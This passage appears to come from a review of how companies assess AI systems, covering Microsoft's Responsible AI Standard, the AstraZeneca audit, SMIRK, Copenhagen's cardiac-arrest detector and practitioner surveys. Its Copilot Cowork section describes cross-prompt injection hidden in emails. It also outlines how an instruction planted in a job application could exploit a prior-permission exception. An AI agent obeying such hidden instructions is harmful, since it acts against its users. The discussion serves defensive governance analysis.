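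For this harm, the team considers goal F1, which concerns the quality of service for different groups, and goal F2. It picks F2 and writes that it will compare groups and redesign the system if the predictions or the allocation of beds differ. F2 was the right choice because, if the team had compared only the accuracy of the predictions, the system could have passed by correctly predicting that poorer patients would leave early.

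Microsoft's form also avoids a weakness of ALTAI, whose questions about explanations cover only the system's users. The team lists separately who will make decisions with the system and whom the decisions will be about. Under the Standard, it must then evaluate whether both groups can interpret the system's results reasonably well. The job-ranking team would have to test its explanations on applicants as well as recruiters.

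Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team must update it at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release. But the form's minimum requirement for sign-off is that the manager responsible for the product verifies that it is complete. Who else reads it depends on the compliance process in that part of the company. Without a critical outside reader, the form is only a self-assessment. Microsoft warns in another form, its *RAI Assessment Template*, that an assessment cannot certify that a system is completely safe or fair.

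### The 2026 version

Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023. In 2024 and 2025 it issued guidance on newer capabilities, such as memory that lasts between conversations and agents that operate a computer. According to Microsoft's 2026 transparency report, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams then helped rebuild the whole Standard. The company also checked the new design against more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

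The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for a single customer. The Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers to the public through its websites and products. Microsoft would have to follow the Developer Chapter if it built the job-ranking system for an employer, and the Deployer Chapter if it bought the finished system to hire its own staff.

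A Microsoft team that deploys an application must study the maker's documentation of its intended uses, limitations and possible misuse. The team then evaluates the risks of its own use, reduces them where appropriate, and records the remaining risks and its reasons for going ahead. It must also monitor the application and plan for incidents. Microsoft published four case studies of responsible deployment, but they all concern its own products, to which the chapter does not yet apply. They therefore do not show how a team judges a system whose development it did not see.

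The Developer Chapter distinguishes three layers. *Models* are the trained systems, such as the image generator MAI-Image-2. *Platform services* let developers build and run AI, and *applications* are the finished products people use. *Core requirements* apply at every layer. The first is to "know" the technology, which includes determining whether its capabilities or uses call for extra checks. *Scenario requirements* apply only in particular cases, such as the most advanced models, agentic AI or sensitive interactions.

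A version of the job-ranking system that looks up employers and sends invitations by itself would have to meet the core requirements for applications and the scenario requirements for agents. If it also coached applicants in long conversations and remembered them, it might come under the Sensitive Interactions Policy, which requires techniques to prevent human-like behaviour, limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, and stronger protection for young people.

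Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that the core requirements always apply, while the scenario requirements can change as capabilities and risks change. This is a practical way to deal with how fast the products change. The report describes the structure of the Standard but does not set out the individual requirements, so readers cannot use it to repeat the exercise with goal F2 on the new version.

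### How a project gets its requirements

In 2022 a team marked whether each goal applied and had to explain every "no" for the transparency and fairness goals. Now an employee answers a few factual questions, and software assigns the project its requirements. For the job-ranking system, suitable questions might be whether its output affects who gets a job, whether it can send messages without approval and whether it remembers people between sessions. An engineer can answer these without deciding whether the product is "high-risk", so two engineers are more likely to agree.

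Microsoft had already used questions in this way to prepare for the European Union's ban on certain AI practices, which took effect in February 2025. It sent engineering teams a survey to find out whether any existing system might involve a banned practice, such as social scoring. Experts read the answers and followed up where something was unclear. Microsoft then kept the questions in the software that teams use to document new systems.

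With automatic routing, a wrong or outdated answer can remove a requirement without anyone deciding to remove it. For example, the job-ranking team might truthfully answer in January that its system cannot send messages, then add that feature in March and forget to update the answer. Microsoft says it introduced quality controls along with the new questions, but it does not report how often the controls find a mistake.

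### Three triggers for a Sensitive Use review

Some projects need an additional review, which Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI oversees. A project qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three triggers:

- *Legal status or life opportunities*: the system could have a consequential impact on them. Microsoft's example is a system that prioritises access to healthcare services.
- *Injury*: the system could cause significant physical or psychological injury. The example is a workplace safety alert system in an industrial environment.
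- *Human rights*: the system could restrict or undermine people's ability to realise them. The example is a computer vision system in public spaces that could restrict the right to assembly.

The job-ranking system clearly meets the first, because the 2022 form lists employment among the opportunities it covers. The third is harder to apply, because Microsoft says in the same form that AI can affect nearly every internationally recognised human right. Read literally, this would cover almost any product, so somebody has to judge which effects are serious enough to count.

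Microsoft maintains a separate list of *Restricted Uses*, which it updates from time to time. After the European ban, it added the prohibited practices to that list. Under the Deployer Chapter, a deployment in a restricted category cannot go ahead, while a Sensitive Use goes through a review that may add further steps.

### Copilot Cowork, from mapping to release

Copilot Cowork is an AI agent that works inside a person's Microsoft 365 account, where it can arrange meetings or send emails with attachments on request. Microsoft says Copilot Cowork's agentic capabilities qualified it for a Sensitive Use review. None of the three triggers mentions agents, and the case study does not identify which one applied. The decision seems reasonable because an assistant that can send emails could do several kinds of harm, but it suggests that the triggers are open to interpretation.

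Microsoft describes the work in four steps. In the first, mapping, the Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified the main risks. Users could get around the safeguards with cleverly worded requests, and attackers could use *cross-prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. The agent could also produce harmful content or unreliable results.

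The developers then measured these risks with custom tests of whether Cowork avoided harmful output, resisted both kinds of attack, kept to its task and based its answers on relevant material. In the case study, Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" with no loss of performance, but does not say what it was higher than. It also gives no rates and does not say whether people or AI models judged the responses, which matters because AI judges can be misleading.

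To manage the risks, the team made Cowork ask for approval before sending or changing any content, unless the user's original instructions already gave permission. Cowork can access only what the user can access, and it warns the user when it detects a possible injection. It also refuses to evaluate the performance of individual employees or to profile people by protected characteristics.

An attacker could exploit the exception for prior permission. If a recruiter tells Cowork to answer all of today's applicants, that might count as permission to send the replies, and Cowork would then not ask for approval before following an instruction hidden in one of the applications. The other safeguards might still stop the attack, but a reader cannot tell how likely that is without test results.

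Microsoft released Cowork in stages, first through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and then generally in June. The case study shows that a review took place and which safeguards the product has. It does not separate the safeguards the reviewers asked for from those the developers had already planned, so it does not show how much the review contributed.

Copilot Health answers medical questions using users' health records and wearable data. Its case study is more specific about one risk. A user who mentions calf pain may leave out a recent long-haul flight, which could point to a blood clot, so the team designed the product to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, helped evaluate it. Microsoft released it to selected adults in the United States in May 2026. Again, the published account does not report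 how often the product asked the right question before and after the change.

Microsoft's clearest example of a test changing a product is in its account of MAI-Image-1, an earlier image generator. Testers noticed that the model could show children when a request only implied them, such as a request for people jumping on a trampoline. The team adjusted the safety filter and accepted that it would also block some harmless images. In that account, Microsoft does not report how much the risk fell or mention a Sensitive Use review.

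### What Microsoft counts

Microsoft's 2026 report contains more figures about reviews than most of Google's progress reports:

| Number | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,900 | Since 2019 | Sensitive Use submissions |
| Over 450 | July 2025 to June 2026 | Sensitive Use submissions, included in the 1,900 |
| More than 30% of the 450 | July 2025 to June 2026 | Cases about agentic AI, agents that operate computers, or autonomy in office software |
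| Nearly 30% of the 450 | July 2025 to June 2026 | Custom solutions for customers |
| Nearly 2,500 | July 2025 to June 2026 | Reviews of generative AI products and features before release |

In one summary, Microsoft reports that 30 percent of the 2,500 generative AI reviews were for agentic AI, but in the detailed section on Sensitive Uses it applies that percentage to the 450 Sensitive Use reviews. Adding the two totals would probably count some projects twice, since Copilot Cowork, a generative AI product, had a Sensitive Use review.

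The figures are good evidence of effort. Nearly a quarter of all Sensitive Use submissions came in the latest year, about twice the average rate of the earlier years. The 2,500 generative AI reviews amount to about ten per working day, so either many people do them or most are brief. Based on the share of custom solutions, roughly 135 reviews concerned work for particular customers, the kind of deal that is missing from Google's 2026 list of review forums. About a fifth of these were in healthcare and life sciences, and a tenth in financial services.

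The growth is harder to interpret. Microsoft may have become better at finding sensitive projects, started more of them, or begun to count agents that it would previously have let through. Only the first explanation would mean that the process had improved.

Microsoft does not say in its 2026 report how many cases it refused, delayed or changed. In the 2025 report, it describes the Sensitive Uses team's work as "hands-on counseling", which suggests that the team's main work is advice rather than outright refusal. Advice can be more useful than a veto if it comes early, while the design is still easy to change. But a count of 450 projects does not show how many of them followed the advice.

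Microsoft could feasibly publish the outcomes of its Sensitive Uses reviews, because it already does so for problems that people report after release. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025 and turned more than 600 into full AI safety or security cases. The company breaks these down by result. For example, 28 percent were not vulnerabilities, and 13 percent involved harm from an AI system's behaviour. A similar table for Sensitive Uses could show how many projects went ahead unchanged, went ahead with new safeguards, narrowed their intended uses or stopped.

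Even that table would leave out projects that should have had a review and did not. To estimate how many there are, Microsoft could pick 200 projects at random from those that no trigger caught and have experts examine them. If six met a trigger, the system would be missing about 3% of such projects. Microsoft would learn more about the routing questions from this estimate than from another year's total.

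### Reviews by trigger and reviews by precedent

Microsoft's triggers determine whether a project gets an additional review, while Google's precedents help reviewers decide what to do with a project. Anyone who reads the triggers can work out that a system for ranking job applicants needs a Sensitive Use review, and could object if it never had one. Outsiders cannot predict Google's decisions in this way because they do not have its library of past cases.

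Once a project is under review, that advantage mostly disappears. The triggers do not specify how much risk is acceptable or which safeguards are enough. Microsoft's reviewers presumably compare new cases with earlier ones they remember, but the company publishes only a few case studies. It is therefore as hard for an outsider to check whether Microsoft treats similar products alike as it is to check whether Google does.

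Fixed triggers also encourage teams to describe their products in ways that avoid them. The job-ranking team could call its system a document-sorting tool. Factual questions about what the output affects make this harder, though not impossible. Relabelling a product is less effective when reviewers use precedents, because they can look at what the product does and see that it resembles an earlier case.

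A greater difficulty is that people can only write triggers for dangers they have thought of. Microsoft set up an Emerging Technologies programme in 2025 to examine new capabilities, such as memory and agents that operate computers, before it has formal rules for them. Its Sensitive Uses team also looks across cases for lessons that could become policy. Google similarly turned several decisions about imitating voices into a company-wide rule.

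In both companies, individual cases can lead to general rules. Microsoft has a practical advantage here because its automatic routing can send a new scenario requirement to every team whose answers match it, even teams that have never spoken to a reviewer, provided they answered the questions correctly.

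## Case reports of complete assessments

Google and Microsoft have published rules for their reviews and some of the decisions, but neither has published a whole review with its questions, answers, disagreements and result. Researchers have come closer by writing up single assessments from start to finish. These case reports can show whether a method is workable and how much time it takes. One case can also disprove a general claim, such as that a more accurate system always leads to better decisions, but it cannot show how often any of this happens. The findings also depend heavily on who picked the case.

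### The audit of AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca is a drug company with headquarters in Cambridge, England, and more than 76,000 employees. In the last quarter of 2021, it underwent an audit of how it governs its use of AI. Mökander and Floridi observed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and went through the audit, and reported on it in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022). They joined weekly online meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. They took notes instead of recording the interviews, to put people at ease.

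AstraZeneca uses AI to look for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects by urgency, among other things. In November 2020 its board published five principles. The use of data and AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial.

A compliance document then broke down each principle into more concrete statements. Under fairness, for instance, the company promises to try to use "robust, inclusive datasets" and to treat people and communities equitably in the design, process and outcomes of its systems. Under transparency, it promises to be open about the strengths and limitations of its AI. These statements are requirements rather than criteria. A reviewer could not use them to decide whether a dataset in which 30 percent of the patients are women is inclusive enough for a system that predicts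 heart disease.

Each business area could set up its own AI governance, as long as it followed the principles. The company supported them with an online playbook on developing, testing and deploying AI, and with an internal consultancy service that advised and monitored projects. It also created an AI resolution board to review high-risk uses. A system's risk level, from low to high, depended on the harm it could do to people or the company, and on how far it made decisions without human judgement. Mökander and Floridi do not report any of the board's decisions.

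A large professional services firm carried out the audit, and AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated it. The researchers had signed a confidentiality agreement and do not name the firm. The firm's auditors examined AstraZeneca's overall structures and processes, then looked at selected projects in depth. They interviewed the people responsible, read samples of the documentation and asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system is fair.

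The auditors did not examine any source code, datasets or outputs. This surprised some staff, one of whom said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because it requires less access to confidential data and can improve the processes that shape future systems. They accept that it cannot verify claims about the effects self-learning systems may have over time.

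The limitation also applies to simpler systems. At the job-ranking company, these auditors might have found that nobody had defined "equally qualified", but they would not have calculated the ratio between women and men themselves.

The audit took 14 weeks. AstraZeneca's employees spent about 2,000 hours on it, the equivalent of three or four people working full time. The company also had to pay the auditors. About four full-time staff had worked on putting the principles into practice during 2020 and 2021. Mökander and Floridi nevertheless call the audit "relatively light-touch", so one that tested individual systems would presumably have taken considerably more time and money.

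### Four difficulties at AstraZeneca

Common standards were hard to apply across the company. The research department builds many of its own systems, while the commercial department mostly uses data analysis software for sales. Researchers tended to think of risks to patients, and commercial staff of risks to money and contracts, so the two departments could give the same system different risk levels.

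Outside suppliers made the audit harder. When the auditors asked how one system had been trained, an employee answered, "We don't have access to that data." If a company applies its principles more strictly to systems it builds than to systems it buys, managers can get around them by buying. Mökander and Floridi therefore recommend adding ethical criteria to the existing procurement rules.

AstraZeneca also struggled to decide which systems the principles covered. One manager objected, "We are not doing any AI projects", because the team used only long-established statistical techniques. The company stopped trying to define AI and listed examples instead. A t-test, which checks whether two groups differ by more than chance would explain, is out of scope when a researcher uses it to analyse data, but an automated statistical test that helps assign patients to arms of a clinical trial is in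 scope.

This is a sensible way to draw the line because it depends on how a system affects people, not on how sophisticated its mathematics is. But AstraZeneca had only a list of examples and no complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business areas to identify and select projects for the in-depth audits. This is probably the audit's most serious weakness, because a department could leave out a troublesome system on purpose or because nobody there thought of it as AI.

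The company took more than six months to agree on the principles and another year to introduce them. When the auditors arrived, staff in some parts of the company still did not know about the compliance document. The approaching audit gave managers a reason to discuss the principles with their teams, but one employee worried that people were now preparing for the audit instead of trying to do the right thing.

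The remaining difficulty was how to measure outcomes. Mökander and Floridi warn that a measure tends to stop being useful once it becomes a target, and that yes/no checklists can turn an audit into box-ticking. They conclude that the main purpose of metrics is to prompt discussion and inform design rather than to decide whether a system is ethical. They may be right that discussion produces better information, since one of the auditors told them that the most useful answers came from follow-up questions. But a company that uses numbers only to start discussions will find it hard to show later that anything has improved.

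The study also does not measure the audit's effect on AstraZeneca's AI systems. It describes the difficulties of the audit but includes neither the auditors' conclusions nor an example of a system that the company changed. The closest evidence of an effect is one employee's comment that working with the AI ethics team had raised new points to consider when developing a system.

### Advice from the people who ran it

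A companion paper turns the experience into advice for other companies. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, make four recommendations:

- Build on existing procedures, for example by updating the requirements for new software instead of adding a separate ethics step.
- Describe the systems that the rules cover instead of looking for a perfect definition of AI. AstraZeneca held "countless meetings" on this, and had to trade off how precise, how easy to apply and how general the description should be.
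- Manage risks when buying systems as well as when developing them.
- Train staff continuously, with visible support from senior executives, and let people raise problems without fear of blame.

The two papers draw on the same audit but give different advice about common standards. Mökander and Floridi would use uniform procedures across the company to check compliance with laws and regulations, and adapt the risk checks to each business area. Mökander and colleagues note that laws differ between countries and sectors, so checking every business area against the same rules is not always feasible. They would instead put every area through a common risk audit in which managers can justify their own approach. The single audit evidently did not provide enough evidence to choose between the two recommendations.

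AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which the University of Oxford administered. Three of the five people who wrote the companion paper were AstraZeneca employees who had helped introduce the governance they describe. They know it first-hand, but they are also judging their own work. Their account of what went wrong is more convincing than their claim that the four practices would work elsewhere, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own difficulties.

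### SMACTR, an internal audit that includes tests

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method in which auditors test the system themselves, which would fill the largest gap in the AstraZeneca audit. Eight of the nine people who wrote it worked at Google, and the ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation to which Google belongs. The auditors are employees on a dedicated team who work alongside the developers before launch. They can look at training data and unfinished models, which companies seldom show to outsiders.

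SMACTR is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Raji and colleagues explain them with two clients of an imaginary consulting firm. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

1. *Scoping.* The auditors clarify what the system is for, look at similar systems and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. A bad photo booth would annoy or exclude some customers. A bad screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family.
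2. *Mapping.* The auditors find out who is responsible for what and interview them. They also begin a *failure modes and effects analysis*, a method from safety engineering for listing foreseeable failures. The booth might not work for autistic people or for people whose culture treats smiling more formally. The screening tool might miss an abused child, or overwhelm staff with false alarms.
3. *Artifact collection.* The auditors check that the developers have produced the necessary documents. These include a *model card*, which describes how a model was built and how well it works for different groups, and a *datasheet*, which does the same for a dataset. The datasheet for the smile detector reveals that about 78 percent of the faces belong to people aged 45 or younger.
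4. *Testing.* The auditors try to provoke the failures on their list. They show the smile detector pictures designed to confuse it, and give the screening tool a range of family profiles to see whether it has learned to associate race or poverty with abuse. They then rate each risk by how likely and how severe it is.
5. *Reflection.* The auditors compare the results with the firm's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The firm could retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off until a customer switches it on, and explain how it stores the pictures. It could then go ahead with the booth. It might delay the screening tool or cancel it.

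SMACTR requires auditors to list possible failures before testing, just as *capAI* requires companies to set their criteria before testing. It also produces a file of documents from every stage, which others can later use to reconstruct why the firm made a decision.

The examples illustrate the method but are not evidence that it works. Nobody at the imaginary firm complains about the delay or the loss of a client, although Raji and colleagues describe their audit as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and want it to slow development down. They also leave open which systems a company should audit and what result is good enough. They expect engineers to ask how similar error rates must be across groups, and suggest that people could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. They acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and will find it hard to stay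 independent.

### ALTAI applied to an emergency brake

Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, worked through ALTAI, the European expert group's questionnaire, for a real prototype called SMIRK. SMIRK is open-source software that makes a car brake for pedestrians. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for pedestrians, and the car brakes if it detects one. If the image looks too different from the training data, a component called the safety cage rejects it and SMIRK asks the driver to take over.

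However, Borg and colleagues invented the supplier, "Company X", which develops SMIRK for a carmaker and later releases versions that learn from data collected on the road. When they write that Company X has a data protection officer and trains its employees in fairness, they describe what such a company should do rather than practices they observed.

Eight people carried out the assessment. Two from Lund University wrote a draft, and two from the research institute RISE revised it with particular attention to ethics. Four from Infotiv, a company in Gothenburg, then checked it from an industrial perspective. All eight had taken part in workshops for the SMIRK project, so this was a self-assessment, although the second and third groups each reviewed a draft that others had written.

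They found most of ALTAI applicable but left out several groups of questions:

| Questions left out | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Whether users know they are dealing with AI, or could become attached to it | The driver interacts with the car as a whole, not with SMIRK |
| Whether users learn about the system's benefits and limits | The carmaker has to explain these |
| Accessibility for people with disabilities | The carmaker designs the controls and displays |
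| Effects on the environment, work and society | A driver-assistance system has only a marginal, indirect effect |
| Redress for people harmed | The driver remains ultimately responsible |

It makes sense not to ask whether drivers might become emotionally attached to an emergency braking system. The last two omissions are harder to defend. Preventing collisions with pedestrians is an effect on society, and presumably the reason for building SMIRK. A pedestrian injured because of faulty software may also want redress from the supplier, whatever the driver's responsibility. Leaving questions to the carmaker is reasonable only if the carmaker answers them. A modern car can contain dozens of such systems, and if every supplier omits the accessibility questions, somebody still has to check whether a deaf driver will notice the warnings.

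The assessment produced a list of design measures for later development. The car should show the driver whether SMIRK is working in conditions it was built for. Drivers should have a button or voice command to report unnecessary braking, because later versions could not otherwise learn from this mistake. The company should consult older people, wheelchair users, ethnic minorities and children about its data, and test the model for bias. The case shows that using ALTAI can produce ideas, but not that it improved the braking system, because Borg and colleagues do not compare the design before and after the assessment.

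Company X defines fairness as the absence of unwanted bias that systematically favours privileged groups, but does not adopt a measure of fairness. A criterion might be that SMIRK detects wheelchair users at least 98 percent as often as people on foot.

Such a criterion would matter because Borg and colleagues consider unnecessary braking the greater hazard. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses, while a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. But if engineers make SMIRK brake less readily, it will generally miss more pedestrians, and wheelchair users could make up a large share of those missed if the training data contain few of them.

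Borg and colleagues recommend three changes for a new version of ALTAI. It should have variants for different stages of a system's life, because many of the current questions seem to assume a finished product. It should also have versions for particular fields, such as cars, medicine and finance. Finally, it should be reorganised, because the part on technical robustness covers too much and the part on accountability repeats questions about transparency and safety. Field-specific versions would probably help most, since the eight assessors had to work out for themselves which questions an existing car-safety standard already covered.

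### Z-Inspection and the emergency line in Copenhagen

In a Z-Inspection, experts from several fields assess an AI system together with the people responsible for it. *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023) describes three phases. During set-up, the team checks for conflicts of interest, recruits the experts it needs and agrees on what to examine. In the assessment phase, the experts work through scenarios of how people use the system and describe any problems in their own words. They match these problems to the European guidelines' principles and requirements only afterwards. In the final phase, they make recommendations.

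A team that uses ALTAI starts with the requirements and looks for problems under each. A team that uses Z-Inspection starts with the problems and then links them to requirements, so a doctor can raise a concern that is not on any list. The experts also ask the system's owners for precise claims to check against evidence, partly because they noticed that owners tend to control how a system's future use is described.

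Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, used the method on software for Copenhagen's emergency phone line. When a person's heart stops, the chance of survival falls by roughly 10 percent for every minute without resuscitation. The dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from what a bystander says and explain how to do chest compressions. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, a later paper on the same software, dispatchers recognised about 75 percent of cases. The software transcribes the conversation and alerts the dispatcher if the words suggest a cardiac arrest. The dispatcher can ignore the alert. The emergency service put the software into regular use in autumn 2020.

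About 30 people took part in the assessment, including doctors, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists. They worked through what happens in a call and what each person involved wants. The caller needs simple instructions, for example, while the family of a patient who dies may want to know whether a person or a machine made a mistake. Four working groups then listed problems independently, so that no single view would influence everyone, and merged their lists into ten ethical issues and nine tensions between values.

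### A better detector that did not help the dispatchers

The most important evidence came from two studies by the people who had introduced the software. In the first, they ran it on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The software detected more of the arrests than the dispatchers had, and it took a median of 44 seconds to detect an arrest, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. But only 21 percent of its alerts were correct, compared with 33 percent of the dispatchers' suspicions.

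Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, then tested the software in a randomised trial. Dispatchers saw its alerts in some calls but not in others, and when they saw one, they were supposed to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. The software again detected more arrests than dispatchers alone, but dispatchers did not recognise significantly more arrests when they saw its alerts.

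A reviewer who had looked only at the earlier study would have had good reason to approve the software. It was faster and missed fewer patients, but it did not improve the decisions it was meant to support. The same could happen with the job-ranking system if recruiters ignored a good ranking. The emergency service began using the software before Blomberg and colleagues published the trial.

Zicari and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Dispatchers may not have trusted the alerts, or may have grown tired of them because about four in five were wrong. The alert's design, on which the dispatchers had been consulted, may not have conveyed enough urgency. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the software as an example of a system that gives no explanations, and this lack may also have made the alerts easier to dismiss. Nobody had tested these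 hypotheses when the team reported its findings.

The team also found it unclear when a dispatcher may reject an alert. Requiring dispatchers to follow the software might save lives, since it detects more arrests. But this would also take control away from trained staff and send ambulances to many people who do not need them, which could delay help for someone else.

The software missed more cardiac arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a strong dialect, whereas some dispatchers could switch to another language. Callers did not know that software was analysing the conversation. Zicari and colleagues could not establish whether the software counted as a medical device, which would have subjected it to stricter safety rules.

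Zicari and colleagues classified eight of the nine tensions, including fairness against accuracy, as "true dilemmas", which any AI system for this task would face. Vetter and colleagues explain that for a true dilemma the main recommendation is to be open about the trade-off, whereas for a "dilemma in practice" the team may recommend a technical remedy, such as collecting more data. The label seems wrong for fairness against accuracy, because training the software on calls in more languages could improve both, and Zicari and colleagues themselves call for broader training data elsewhere in their report.

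The team had no access to the software's code, which belonged to the company that built it. It obtained anonymised data from the trial and reproduced the results, a kind of check that the AstraZeneca auditors did not attempt. Its 2021 report covers the work up to the list of issues and leaves the verification of the requirements to a later paper, so the ten issues are well-argued but unconfirmed concerns.

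Zicari and colleagues call their team independent but also describe the work as a self-assessment. Stig Nikolaj Blomberg, who led the group behind the software and ran the trial, took part in the assessment and co-wrote the report. The software company was excluded because of its commercial interest. Blomberg's involvement gave the experts information they could not have obtained otherwise, and they still questioned whether the software was of any use.

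By 2023 the method's developers had used it on five systems. In one case, two experts disagreed about a tool that helps dermatologists detect skin cancer, and the discussion led the tool's developers to refine its main goal. This is the clearest example in these reports of an assessment changing a system, although the assessors reported it themselves.

In another case, more than 40 experts examined a system that analyses the lungs of COVID-19 patients and described over 50 issues. Working groups assigned similar issues to very different requirements among the seven, and the team needed language software to find the duplicates. If a company scores each requirement separately, the same flaw could lower the score for transparency or safety, depending on who noticed it. Vetter and colleagues now recommend teams of 10 to 20.

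### Who chose the cases and who paid

| Case | Who chose it | Who paid | What the assessors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | The company commissioned the audit, and its business areas helped to select the projects | AstraZeneca paid the auditors and funded one researcher's studentship | Processes and documents, but no AI system |
| SMIRK | The project's own members | Lund University and Swedish and European research programmes | The planned design, against ALTAI |
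| Copenhagen emergency line | The outside experts, together with the head of the project | The experts volunteered, and the system's owners paid nothing | Trial data, which they reanalysed |

Vetter and colleagues could not find enough qualified volunteers with time to review code, check security or try to make the systems misbehave. A professional firm can assign staff to such work for 14 weeks. Unlike volunteers, however, the firm may hope that the client will hire it again, which a harsh verdict could prevent.

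In all three cases, those in charge of the system or company agreed to the assessment and controlled much of the information. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that owners can withhold evidence or ignore the recommendations. Owners who expect a bad result are also less likely to agree to an assessment, so the published cases probably come from organisations that were more cooperative than most.

Mökander and colleagues consider drug companies such as AstraZeneca well placed to govern AI because they have long experience with sensitive data and strict regulation. If AstraZeneca could not give its auditors a complete list of its AI systems, a company without that experience is unlikely to find it easier.

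None of the three reports deals with generative AI, whose errors are harder to count. In Copenhagen, the researchers could find the missed cardiac arrests in a national register. If the emergency service replaced the alert with a chatbot that advised callers directly, the experts could still work through the scenarios, but they would have no register showing how often the chatbot had given bad advice.

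## What practitioners and executives say in interviews and surveys

Case reports describe only assessments that somebody chose to write up. Researchers therefore ask the people who build and review AI systems, or the executives in charge, how companies check the many systems that never become case studies. Staff mostly say this work has become better organised but that launch dates still take priority over it. Executives are more positive, and about half of those in one large survey see responsible AI as a way to increase revenue.

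### A review of 161 studies

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. They started with 45 papers they already knew and searched four computer science databases for terms such as "responsible AI", "fairness" and "red teaming". They also searched databases for other fields, but read only the first 300 results of each query. Then they followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new.

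They included only peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that collected evidence from people in industry. They excluded papers that only present a tool, studies of software ethics in general, and studies whose participants all came from universities or the public sector.

Interviews are the most common method in the collection, appearing in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants. Surveys appear in 28 papers (201 participants on average) and workshops in 26 (12 on average). Only three papers report observing people at work, and two report controlled experiments. The evidence therefore consists almost entirely of what people say about their own work. Participants can usually say whether their company has a review form, who reads it and what gets in their way. They may not want to admit that nobody reads the form, and they are less likely to know whether it has made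 any system fairer.

Most of the studies in the collection concern systems that predict or classify, not generative AI, and only nine papers include participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues give the share of papers with American participants as about 80 percent in one place and 38 percent in another, but the United States is the most studied country by either figure.

Five of the nine people who wrote the literature review work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's own reviews of AI systems are part of the subject. All nine had published studies that met the criteria, so they were partly summarising their own work. Their conclusions are mostly unflattering to companies, so the affiliation is less likely to have softened them.

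### From personal initiative to regular work

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their jobs, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Deng and colleagues cite a 2019 study led by Kenneth Holstein, on what practitioners needed to make their systems fairer, as evidence that some teams dealt with gaps between races or genders only after outsiders reported them. Metcalf and Moss (2019) found that some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. Hong and colleagues (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners with experience of explaining AI models. These practitioners made up their own methods because their companies had no set process.

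Checks of this kind depend on who is on the team. At the job-ranking company, an engineer who had read about bias in hiring might compare the results for women and men, but nobody would repeat the test after that engineer left.

Studies since 2023 describe more formal practices. Some companies now employ responsible AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Some teams have standard procedures for fairness tests, or keep databases of user-reported failures. A few studies found that good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets, whereas people previously did it out of conscience.

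The best evidence of change over time comes from Emmanuelle Vaast (2025), who interviewed the same 26 AI developers in 2020 and 2023. They saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue, regardless of their experience with AI ethics work. Because the sample was the same, the change cannot come from recruiting more conscientious developers the second time. It could still partly reflect what had become normal to say by 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a public topic.

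Marie Oldfield (2024) instead compared a new survey with Holstein's 2019 results, and found that a larger share of respondents in the new survey considered fairness important in their modelling work. This comparison is weaker because the two surveys had different designs and reached different people, but it found a change in the same direction.

Practitioners in different regions tend to be aware of different issues. European practitioners often say they learned about these issues through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and they tend to think of privacy first. Di (2023) found that technology workers in the United States worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while those in China were more hopeful that it would narrow income gaps between regions. With so few studies from Asia, it is hard to tell how far this difference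 extends.

Reviewers also cannot assume that the public shares practitioners' priorities. Jakesch and colleagues (2022) surveyed AI practitioners, a representative sample of the US population and a group of crowdworkers. The practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the other two groups gave more weight to safety and privacy.

Asking people would help, but companies that involve users mostly do so after settling the main features, and often through user researchers or customer support. At the job-ranking company, even involving users would reach only the recruiters, not the applicants.

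### Behind the launch date

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give this work a lower priority than developing and releasing AI. Responsible AI teams are short of staff, especially designers and policy specialists. They often have to fit their tests into schedules and budgets that product teams set. Participants in studies by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025) said that unreasonable deadlines had limited them to superficial checks for bias. When the work would cost money or delay a launch, people who argue for it often meet resistance from their managers. Some of their colleagues avoid the work and choose projects with more resources.

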